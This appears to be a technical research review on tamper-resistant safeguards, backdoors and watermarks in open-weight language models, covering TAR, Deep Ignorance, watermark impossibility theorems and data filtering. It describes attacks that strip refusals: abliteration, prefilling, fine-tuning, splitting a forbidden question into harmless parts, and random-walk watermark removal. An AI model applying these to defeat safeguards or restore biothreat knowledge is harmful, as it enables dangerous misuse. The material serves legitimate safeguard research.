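Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent. For each weight, the training software calculates how fast the loss (a measure of the model's error on the new data) would change if only that weight changed slightly. These rates make up the gradient. The software then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If every rate is zero, no weight moves.

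Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if its gradient is zero. They prove that anyone can convert a network *N* into a network *N*′ that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. *N*′ has one extra layer and is larger by only a constant factor.

The construction puts three copies of *N* side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 if the three results add up to at least 1.5. There are two places where a weight could change:

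- **Inside a copy.** The change affects only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. If all three copies output 1 and the change turns one of them to 0, the total is 2, which is still above 1.5.
- **In the final unit.** The three copies agree, so the total is either 0 or 3. A small change to the threshold or to the weight of one vote makes no difference.

No small change to a single weight affects the output, so the whole gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves *N*′ unchanged, however many steps it runs.

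But the proof considers only one weight at a time. If someone makes the same change in two copies, the total in the example falls to 1 and the output flips. Gradient descent never finds this change, because it calculates its direction from the effects of single weights. Someone who holds the weights can make the change directly, or can delete two of the copies and the final unit, which leaves the original network.

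Ordinary training can also differ from what the theorem assumes. Many training programs shrink all the weights slightly at every step, whatever the gradient is, and this would alter *N*′. The proof also uses units that switch abruptly between 0 and 1, which are hard to train because a slight change to a weight usually has no effect. Language models use units that respond to small changes, and they output probabilities, so the majority vote doesn't carry over directly.

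The signature backdoor persists because the data for further training won't contain a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the key. The signature check therefore gives the same negative result on every example. If the check ends in a unit that outputs zero for any negative input, slightly changing the weights inside it has no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero. The bank could fine-tune the rest of the classifier for months without disturbing the backdoor.

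### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank can also leave the weights alone and change how it uses the classifier. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this sometimes removes every backdoor, including undetectable ones.

Their method builds on random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s. It replaces one question with several random questions whose answers together give the answer to the original. For example, suppose a model should multiply its input by a fixed number, 7, which the user doesn't know, and return the remainder after dividing by 101. For an input of 20, the right answer is 39, but an attacker has made the model return 0.

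The user picks a random number, say 55, and splits 20 into 55 and −35. Modulo 101, −35 is equivalent to 66, so the user asks the model about 55 and 66. The model returns 82 and 58, which add up to 140, or 39 modulo 101.

The attacker couldn't have known that the user would pick 55, even if they expected a question about 20. Each of the two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs. If the attacker has corrupted the answers for five inputs, both answers the user gets are correct at least 90% of the time. If the user repeats this 25 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance that it is wrong is less than one in a million.

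Random self-reduction is stronger than averaging over slightly altered copies of the input, which an attacker can defeat by corrupting every input close to the target. It queries the model on inputs spread over all possible inputs, so an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of them, which would make the model visibly inaccurate.

With real numbers, the user can't split the input, because one of the parts may fall outside the range the model handles. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through the input. They run the model on both points and extend the line through the two outputs back to the input.

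This magnifies small errors. Suppose the true answer is 1 at the input and rises by 1 for each unit of distance along the line. At distances of 8 and 10 the model should return 9 and 11, but it returns 9.1 and 10.9. The line through these values gives 1.9 at the input, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.9. With *n* input numbers, the error can grow by a factor of about *n*. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. A refined version of the method keeps the average answer correct if the errors in the real data are harmless random noise.

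The method works for three classes of functions. In each case the real-world answers, not just the model's, must be close to a function in the class, and the inputs must be evenly distributed over a known range.

| Class of function | What the user gets | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees | A complete clean model | The supplied model must be extremely accurate |
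| Linear functions of *n* numbers | A clean answer to one question at a time | Errors grow by a factor of about *n* |
| Polynomials of degree *d* in *n* numbers | A clean answer to one question at a time | Errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d* |

Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, each weight is either zero or above some minimum size. The user queries the supplied model to find which parities have nonzero weight, then estimates those weights from fresh data to build a clean model. If the supplied model is accurate enough, the attacker can't add or remove a parity from the list, so the clean model doesn't depend on anything the attacker did.

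For instance, a standard method of learning decision trees from random examples takes on the order of 10^30 steps when the trees apply at most ten tests to 1,024 yes-or-no variables. The time to clean a supplied model grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the proof applies only if the model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that the method can't work when the right answers follow no pattern. Knowing some of the answers then doesn't help predict the others, so cleaning a model takes no less work than training a new one. They describe their results as preliminary evidence and ask whether real data often has a suitable structure. Nobody has shown that questions about virology have such a structure.

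### Codes that survive some kinds of tampering

The three-copy network is a simple error-correcting code. It stores the same thing three times so that one error doesn't matter. Cryptographers have studied stronger codes for devices such as smart cards, which hold a secret key in memory. An attacker who can't read the memory may still be able to change it, for example by heating the card, and learn something from how the card then behaves.

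No code can correct every change, since an attacker can overwrite the whole memory with a valid encoding of something else. *Non-Malleable Codes* (Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs, 2010) therefore sets a weaker goal. A code is non-malleable against a set of changes if, after any of them, the memory decodes either to the original message or to something unrelated to it. If the message is a secret key, an attacker may be able to replace it with a key of their own but can't turn it into a closely related one, such as the original with its last bit flipped.

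No code can guarantee even this against every change, because a procedure can always decode the memory, flip the last bit of the message and encode the result. This procedure is efficient if the device can encode and decode efficiently.

Non-malleable codes do exist for restricted sets of changes. Dziembowski and colleagues built an efficient one for attackers who decide separately for each bit whether to keep it, flip it, or set it to 0 or 1. *Efficient Non-Malleable Codes and Key-Derivation for Poly-Size Tampering Circuits* (Faust, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2014) shows that an efficient code can resist every attack whose circuit stays within a size limit the designer sets in advance. Decoding and re-encoding must take a circuit larger than that limit.

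A 2004 proposal stored the secret with a digital signature so that the device would reject any altered version. But Dziembowski and colleagues explain that an attacker can learn the secret's first bit by setting it to 0, because the device will still work only if the bit was already 0.

All of these schemes assume that the device decodes its memory with a circuit the attacker can't alter. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that no security is possible if the attacker can replace the computation with one that outputs the whole secret. Someone who holds a model's weights can do this because they choose the software that runs it.

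### An analogy with weights

The theorems about codes therefore don't apply to published weights, but they suggest an analogy in which a model's weights are the encoded message and its behaviour is the message. Running the model is then like decoding, and training is like encoding. Someone with the weights can collect the model's answers, replace the refusals with helpful answers, and train a network on the result. This resembles the procedure that defeats every code, so we might expect that no refusal can survive every efficient change to the weights.

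The analogy also suggests a more realistic goal, which is to ensure that any change within a stated budget either leaves the refusals in place or ruins the model.

The analogy is weaker for missing knowledge than for refusals. Anyone can flip a bit, but replacing a refusal with a correct virology answer requires a source for that answer, and decoding can't recover it from a model that doesn't contain it.

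The two cases also differ in how much compute an attacker needs. A code works only if decoding and re-encoding take more compute than the attacker has. An attacker can easily run a published model, but training one from scratch takes far more compute. The analogy therefore doesn't rule out a safeguard that withstands attackers with much less compute than training requires.

### How long do trained safeguards last?

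TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, aims to resist an attacker who has the weights and can do a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps. Their definition does not cover attacks that use only prompts.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, for example by training the model to do badly on questions about biological weapons. Then, in each of 750 rounds, the developer simulates attacks that fine-tune the model for 64 steps, measures how much dangerous knowledge they recover, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less. Another part of the training preserves the model's general abilities.

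How long a protection withstands an attack can depend on the objective used to train it. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's loss as large as possible, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. Training the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible after an attack worked better, and the model eventually resisted the simulated attacks throughout.

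TAR was tested on a model with 8 billion weights, using four-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives average scores after 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last column shows how much TAR reduced the model's general knowledge, measured before any attack.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
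|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR clearly did better than the earlier methods, but its average result across attacks overstates the protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against some learning rates not used in its training and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Many people already fine-tune this way because it is cheaper.

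TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

The first version of the TAR paper (Tamirisa and colleagues, August 2024) claimed in its abstract that TAR withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. That December, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined safeguards of this type in several case studies and cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. The final version of the TAR paper, from February 2025, cites this work, thanks five of its authors for discussions, and claims that TAR withstands only hundreds of steps.

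*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* later reported two attacks on safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. Both need little compute and no fine-tuning. Abliteration removes the part of the network's internal representation that leads to refusals. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of a helpful answer and lets the model continue. The attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from less than 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the safeguard and the test.

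A safeguard may also hold for the first hundred steps of an attack and then fail. *TamperTest*, a set of tools for comparing safeguards, therefore measures the model throughout an attack instead of only before and after. It has revealed failures in existing defences.

### Who do these results help?

Someone who plants a backdoor gains most from persistence. The victim wants to keep using the network and doesn't know it contains a backdoor, so they will probably fine-tune it in the ordinary way, which the signature backdoor survives. The results on removing backdoors without detecting them help the victim only when the task has a suitable mathematical structure.

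A developer who trains a model to refuse has a harder problem, because the attacker knows about the refusal and will try anything to remove it. Persistence is little help against someone who can delete two copies of a network. Random self-reduction may even help the attacker. If the multiplying model refused to answer only for 20, a user could still work out that answer from its answers for 55 and 66. Questions in ordinary language have no such formula, but splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts follows the same idea.

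If a developer locks a model's virology capability, the part of the model that everyone can use must still lack virology knowledge after the weights are changed. The locked function itself doesn't need to survive, because an attacker who overwrites an encrypted add-on or cleans a hidden virology expert out of the network destroys the capability they wanted. The most relevant experiments are therefore those that try to keep knowledge out of a model, such as TAR's tests on biosecurity.

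*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dangerous material out of the data before the model is trained, so fine-tuning has no suppressed knowledge to bring back and the attacker has to teach the model the subject. The experiments included attacks of up to 10,000 steps. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that an attack of that length would cost about $200. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with size.

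## What do the impossibility results on watermarking add?

Watermark designers and safeguard designers have much the same problem. Both add something to a model or its output that an attacker tries to remove without ruining the rest. Cryptographers have proved several theorems about when a watermark can't survive, which raises the question of whether the same arguments apply to safeguards.

A watermark could also support a keyed lock. If each vetted laboratory received a differently marked copy of the virology add-on, a developer who found a leaked copy could work out who leaked it. The mark would not stop anyone from using the copy.

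The theorems cover marks in three places:

- **In a program:** the detector reads the code or runs it on chosen inputs.
- **In an output:** the detector sees only a text or an image.
- **In a model's weights:** the detector looks for the mark in the weights themselves, or in text that the model writes.

### Marks in programs

A program's owner watermarks it by rewriting it, usually with a secret key, so that a detector can recognise it later. An attacker wins by producing a program that does the same job but that the detector doesn't flag.

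Barak and colleagues proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, no mark can survive when the marked program computes exactly the same function as the original:

1. The attacker applies iO to the marked program.
2. Imagine that someone had instead padded the unmarked original to the same size and applied iO to that. Both programs compute the same function, so no efficient algorithm can tell the two results apart.
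3. The detector is an efficient algorithm, even when it uses a secret key, so it must flag both results about equally often.
4. A useful detector almost never flags an unmarked program. It therefore almost never flags the attacker's program either.

The attacker doesn't need the original program, the key, or any knowledge of how the mark works. If the detector wrongly flags one unmarked program in a million, it will flag the attacker's program about as rarely. Nobody could do this to a language model today, but the theorem shows that a mark is not secure if it exists only in the way the code is written.

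*Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2016) gets around this by letting the marked program give different outputs from the original on a tiny share of inputs. The two programs then no longer compute the same function, so the second step of the proof fails.

They did this for certain pseudorandom functions. In outline, nobody without a secret key can recognise the altered inputs, so an attacker can't correct just those outputs. The attacker would have to change the outputs on many inputs, which would ruin the program. Honest users hardly notice the mark. If it affects one input in 2^64, for example, someone who tries a trillion random inputs has about a 1 in 18 million chance of finding an altered one. (A hidden backdoor also changes a few outputs that only the key holder can find, so an owner could use one as proof of ownership.)

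The 2016 scheme relied on iO. *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions* (Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis, 2018) showed how to watermark pseudorandom functions without it. But *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (Liu and Zhandry, 2024) observes that provably secure watermarks still seem limited to programs that perform cryptographic tasks, such as computing pseudorandom functions and signing or decrypting messages.

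One obstacle to marking a language model this way is that an attacker can collect its answers and train a replacement on them. The training data will almost certainly miss the rare altered inputs. Nobody can learn a pseudorandom function this way, because its outputs look random.

The theorem of Barak and colleagues doesn't apply to refusals. A refusal is one of the model's outputs, and iO leaves every output unchanged, so an attacker couldn't remove the refusals by obfuscating the model.

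### Marks in text and images

Most text watermarks are added while the model is writing. In a common method called KGW, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick a random part of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. The detector counts the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 88 has a z-score of about 6.2, the number of standard deviations it is above that average.

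In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that under certain assumptions no such watermark can be strong. A watermark is strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They point out that the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. For example, a student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay needs only an unmarked essay that would get the same grade.

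The attacker has two tools, which the paper calls oracles:

- The **quality oracle** takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score between 0 and 1.
- The **perturbation oracle** makes a small random change to a response, such as replacing a few words. Many changes may make the response worse, as long as there is always some minimum chance *p* that a change doesn't.

The attacker starts with a marked response and makes a random change. If a quality check scores the new response at least as high as the original, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise they discard it and try another change. Repeating this produces a random walk through the acceptable responses.

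The theorem assumes that the walk mixes, meaning that after enough steps, called the mixing time, the probability of being at any particular response hardly depends on the starting point. This requires that the attacker can get from any acceptable response to any other through a series of acceptable changes, and that the walk doesn't move between groups of responses in a fixed cycle, such as alternating between two groups.

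The attacker makes and judges changes without using the watermark's secret key, so the final response is almost independent of the key. The detector therefore flags it about as often as it flags text unrelated to the model.

If the mixing time is *t*, the attack needs on the order of *t*/*p* changes. It succeeds with probability about (1 − *f*)/2, where *f* is the detector's false-positive rate, so *f* = 10% gives 45%. The formula divides by two because the theorem assumes good mixing only for responses of at least median quality. If nearly all responses mix well, the probability rises to almost 90% at the same false-positive rate.

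### Testing the random walk

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks. A model with 7 billion weights wrote 200-token continuations of news articles, and a smaller model replaced short stretches of that text. A separate model trained on human preferences rated the results, with an extra check for mistakes such as bad grammar. The team also attacked two image watermarks by repainting small random squares, keeping 100 acceptable changes for each image.

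In the table, *p* is the probability that an unmarked image would score at least as high on the detector as the image tested. A threshold of *z* = 1.645 or *p* = 0.05 wrongly flags 5% of unmarked material. The last column gives GPT-4's average rating, from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the attacked version).

| Watermark | Before attack | After attack | GPT-4's verdict |
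|---|---|---|---|
| KGW (text) | *z* = 6.24 | *z* = 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram (text) | *z* = 8.21 | *z* = 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP (text) | *z* = 3.54 | *z* = 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Stable Signature (images) | *p* = 0.000006 | *p* = 0.059 | −0.09 |
| Invisible Watermark (images) | *p* = 0.00002 | *p* = 0.206 | −0.14 |

The attack clearly weakened all five watermarks with little loss of quality. But the detection results are averages, and the researchers chose the number of steps so that the average would cross the threshold. The KGW average was barely below it, so the detector would probably still flag many individual texts. The judgments of text quality also cover only the examples where the attack succeeded.

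A control test showed that the attacker's small model couldn't match the watermarked text by itself. When it wrote 40 continuations alone, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time. The weak model could remove the watermark from a stronger model's writing because of the quality check.

### Objections to the theorem

The assumptions fail for some prompts. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, there may be only one acceptable response, which leaves the attacker no other response to move to. Zhang and colleagues reply that nobody can watermark such a response either, because watermarking requires a choice among several good responses.

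When there are many good responses, it is harder to know whether the walk mixes. Two excellent essays might argue opposite cases, and changing one into the other a few words at a time could require incoherent intermediate versions, which the attacker would reject. The experiments show that the walk gets far enough to weaken these particular marks, but not that it mixes.

The attacker also needs a way to check whether an output is as good as the marked model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the marked model itself, since checking an answer is usually easier than writing one. They expect this to favour attackers more as models improve, but offer no proof.

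Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't give the mixing time for real text, which could be enormous. The researchers concede that their attack is inefficient and that its main advantage is working without any knowledge of the watermark. They also accept that weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes, remain possible. These can be used to keep machine-written text out of training data or to catch people who make little effort to hide it.

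### A limit on the number of altered bits

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit that involves no quality judge and no random walk. They treat a watermark as a secret string of symbols, called a codeword, that the generator hides in the output. The detector must have two properties:

- **Soundness:** it almost never flags a string that has nothing to do with the key.
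- **Robustness:** it still flags the codeword after an attacker has changed up to a given share of the symbols.

Suppose that each symbol is a bit and the attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin flip. The new string is completely random, so a sound detector must not flag it. But it also differs from the original codeword in only about half its bits, so a detector that is robust to changes in slightly more than half the bits must flag it. Therefore no detector can be both sound and robust to that many changes.

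With an alphabet of *q* symbols, a random replacement differs from the original with probability 1 − 1/*q*, so the limit is 75% for four symbols. Weakening soundness doesn't help much, because even a detector that is allowed to wrongly flag half of all unrelated strings must miss close to half of the codewords altered beyond the limit.

Below the limit, a simple scheme works. The codeword is the key itself, and the detector counts the bits in which a string differs from it. A random 16,384-bit string differs from the key in about 8,192 bits, with a standard deviation of 64. A detector that flags strings with fewer than 7,373 differences (45% of the bits) would almost never flag a random string by mistake.

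Francati and colleagues then tested an image watermark that hides 16,384 bits in the signs of the numbers an image generator builds the picture from. The watermark survived blurring and added noise, which changed at most 26% of the recovered signs, and heavy JPEG compression, which changed 32%. But cropping 15 pixels from each side of a 512 × 512 image and stretching it back to full size changed about half of the signs (48% in one example). The picture looked almost the same, and the detector failed in every one of more than a thousand tests.

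This result supports the theorem less than it appears to. Stretching an image moves everything in it slightly, whereas the theorem is about random replacement. When the researchers cropped the image and filled the border with black, which leaves the rest in place, only about 17% of the signs changed. A detector that tried many crops and reversed each one might therefore still find the mark.

The limit also does not account for the quality of the altered output. For example, randomizing every bit of a model's weights would remove its safeguards along with all its capabilities.

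### Marks in the weights of open models

Someone who has a model's weights can avoid a watermark like KGW without a random-walk attack, by running the model with software that doesn't favour green tokens. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to change the weights so that the model produces watermarked text by itself.

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) add a random number to the bias of each token in the model's last layer. The bias is a fixed amount that raises or lowers the token's chance of being chosen. The random numbers form the key. To check a text, the detector adds up the key's numbers for each distinct token in it. For example, if the key raised "river" by 0.8 and lowered "stone" by 0.5, a text containing both would have 0.3 added to its total. The total averages zero for unrelated text and grows with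 length for marked text.

To remove the mark without spoiling the model, the attacker has to move the biases back towards their original values. The proof assumes that, as far as the attacker can tell, the original values are equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked ones. With one dimension for each of *n* tokens, a guessed direction is almost entirely wrong, so the attacker spoils the model long before removing the mark. The developer's change has a length of about √*n*, in units of the typical random number, while the attacker's must be at least about *n*/√(log *n*). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attacker's change must be at least about 60 times as long as the developer's, ignoring constants.

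Christ and colleagues cite the random-walk theorem as a reason they must limit what the attacker knows. An attacker who could train an equally good model would not need to remove the mark. Their proof that the mark can be detected from text also assumes that the attacker changes only the last layer's biases.

In tests on a model with 1.3 billion weights, the detector caught at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens when the mark was strong enough. On a larger model, the researchers imitated an attacker by adding more random noise to the biases. Noise twice the size of a strong mark reduced the quality score to 0 out of 100 (unmarked text scored about 60), but the detector still caught at least half of the responses.

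But Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, point out that no prominent open-weight design has biases in its last layer. The developer would have to add them, and an attacker could remove them. The attacker would know that the original values were all zero, so the proof's main assumption would be false.

*GaussMark* (Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin, 2025) avoids this problem by adding the noise to the model's existing weights. The detector calculates which small changes to those weights would make the text more likely, then checks whether those changes align with the key (*MarkTune*, 2025). The developer can instead use distillation, training the model to imitate a version of itself that uses a mark like KGW.

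Gloaguen and colleagues applied common modifications to watermarked versions of a model with 7 billion weights. The table shows how often the detector detected 200-token texts when it was set to flag 5% of texts without a watermark.

| Change to the model | KGW by distillation | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues' mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 98% | 97% | 99% |
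| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% | 51% |

Ordinary users do these things for their own reasons, so the results probably overstate how well the marks would survive a deliberate attack. Longer training made the mark somewhat more durable. When the researchers distilled a mark into a much smaller model using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million, the detector caught 84% of texts instead of 73% after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text.

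Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, trained a watermark to survive one kind of change, model merging. At each training step they temporarily merged the model with its unmarked original, then adjusted the weights so that the merged version would carry the mark. TAR uses the same idea to protect a safeguard, but simulates fine-tuning attacks instead of merging. With one common merging method, the training raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51.

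Fine-tuning still made the mark much harder to detect. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detection rate fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects. Merging fine-tuned versions of the model recovered some of this loss, but only if the developer had trained the mark to survive merging.

### Could an attacker walk away from a refusal?

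The random walk suggests a similar attack on a model that refuses virology questions. The attacker makes a small random change to the weights, tests whether the model still answers ordinary questions well, and keeps the change if it does. If this walk mixed, the attacker would end up with a random choice from all the networks that do equally well on the test, and a network can do well on it without refusing anything.

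The quality oracle carries over easily, because there are many public tests of general ability. The attacker also has an advantage over someone removing a watermark, who can't check for the mark without the detector's key. Anyone can check for a refusal by asking a forbidden question, so the attacker can stop as soon as the model answers, without waiting for the random walk to mix.

An attacker can also easily make random changes to the weights, and the network usually still works if the changes are small enough. But a model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions, and random steps mostly cancel out. The attacker needs about 7 billion random steps to move the length of one step along a chosen direction, which would take about 220 years if each quality test took one second. The search would be faster if many different changes could remove the refusal, but it would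 still be inefficient.

The proof by Christ and colleagues relies on hiding the right direction from the attacker. Real attackers use fine-tuning or abliteration to work out which direction to take, rather than searching blindly. A developer can't easily hide the direction for a refusal, because the attacker can compare how the model processes requests it refuses with how it processes requests it answers.

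Nobody has shown that the walk through weights would mix. Two networks that perform equally well may be separated by networks that perform badly, and the attacker would reject every step to one of those.

The role of the secret key in watermarking doesn't carry over to refusals. A watermark's key is random, so a response chosen without it is almost certainly unmarked. Refusals have no key, and nobody knows what share of the well-performing networks would refuse. If nearly all of them did, a walk that mixed perfectly would still usually end at a network that refuses. Tamper-resistant training is meant to create this situation near the published weights, by making changes that remove a safeguard also damage the model. The theorem doesn't show that this is impossible.

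### Capabilities that are absent or encrypted

The argument is weaker still if the model never learned virology, because the random walk preserves existing quality and the attacker wants a new ability. The attacker could add a virology exam to the test and keep only the changes that raise the score. But almost all unmarked essays lack a particular watermark, whereas networks with expert knowledge of virology are presumably very rare among those that do well on general tests. If one in a trillion had it, the attacker would need about a trillion independent samples, each from a complete random walk.

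Judging quality also becomes harder, because someone who isn't a virologist can't tell whether a new answer about viruses is right, whereas anyone can see whether a model has refused. A published exam with an answer key would help only with the questions on it. Training the model on virology papers would be far more efficient, but the theorems about watermarks don't show how much training that would take.

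An encrypted add-on gives the attacker no series of working versions to walk through, because correct decryption produces only one set of weights. An attacker could start from a random key and change one bit at a time, but a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong one. The quality test therefore can't show which changes to keep, and the walk is no faster than guessing.

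## Why is a dangerous capability unlike a secret key?

An attacker who can't find the key to an encrypted add-on can ignore the add-on and train the base model on virology themselves.

A random 128-bit key is unrelated to anything else in the world, so someone who had read every book ever printed would still find all 2^128 possible keys equally likely. The proofs for keyed locks depend on this. The attacker's only source of information about the key is the locked program, and the cryptographer controls what that program reveals.

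An attacker can get a capability from many other sources. Scientists have published much of what they learned about viruses from experiments, and an attacker can train the base model on that text or on answers from another model that already has the capability. A base model that reads well and knows ordinary biology has less left to learn. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short French phrases scattered through them.

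### The cheaper of two routes

Let *L* be the effort needed to open the lock, and *T* the least effort needed to teach the capability again by any method, including fine-tuning a different open-weight model or training a new one from scratch. The attacker can choose either route, so they need at most the smaller of the two, min(*L*, *T*). They might need even less if they combine the routes.

Suppose teaching the base model virology costs $20,000, including computing time, training texts and an engineer's wages. The figures in this example are invented.

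| Cost of opening the lock | Cost of teaching | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20,000 | $100 |
| $5,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| $1 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| More than anyone could ever pay | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Replacing the $100 lock with the $5,000 lock makes the attack 50 times as expensive, but replacing the $1 million lock with unbreakable encryption makes no difference, because the attacker can teach the model the capability for $20,000 instead. Once the lock costs more than that to open, the developer can make the attack more expensive only by making the capability harder to teach. Even that may fail if another company publishes an equally good model that anyone can teach virology for $3,000, because the attacker will use that one. A perfect black box has the same limit, since it can't stop anyone from training a different model.

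Designers of safeguards often leave this second route out of their tests. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), for example, considers attackers with a single graphics card and about 100 harmful examples. It acknowledges that someone with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model, which would make protecting the released model less important.

### Leaving the knowledge out

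In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to make dangerous knowledge harder to teach to a model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. To build the filter, they used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects. The strictest version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the term list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

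The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer separately. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

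The team then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents to try to teach them what they had missed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, a milder attack, quickly restored the knowledge that circuit-breaking had suppressed. It had no such effect on the filtered models because they lacked that knowledge to begin with.

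But filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit-breaking made it harder to get answers this way, so the two methods work better together. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is true for looking up facts, but a model might still help someone who has the paper and can't understand it.

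### What does it cost to put the knowledge back?

Computing for the fine-tuning attack costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect data to be the main obstacle, and think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training texts. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

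That obstacle disappears when the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn patterns in proteins' amino acid sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion weights. Most of the relevant sequences are freely available. The researchers are more hopeful about restricting access to data, because their models became good at predicting a family of viruses only after seeing data from that family.

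Other follow-ups use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford hid individual medical tokens instead of removing whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing power. These comparisons measure how little medicine a model picks up from the remaining text, not how much computing power an attacker would need to teach it medicine directly.

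Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this and added a new step to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion weights. The middle columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. A higher loss means the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

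| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Hiding individual tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

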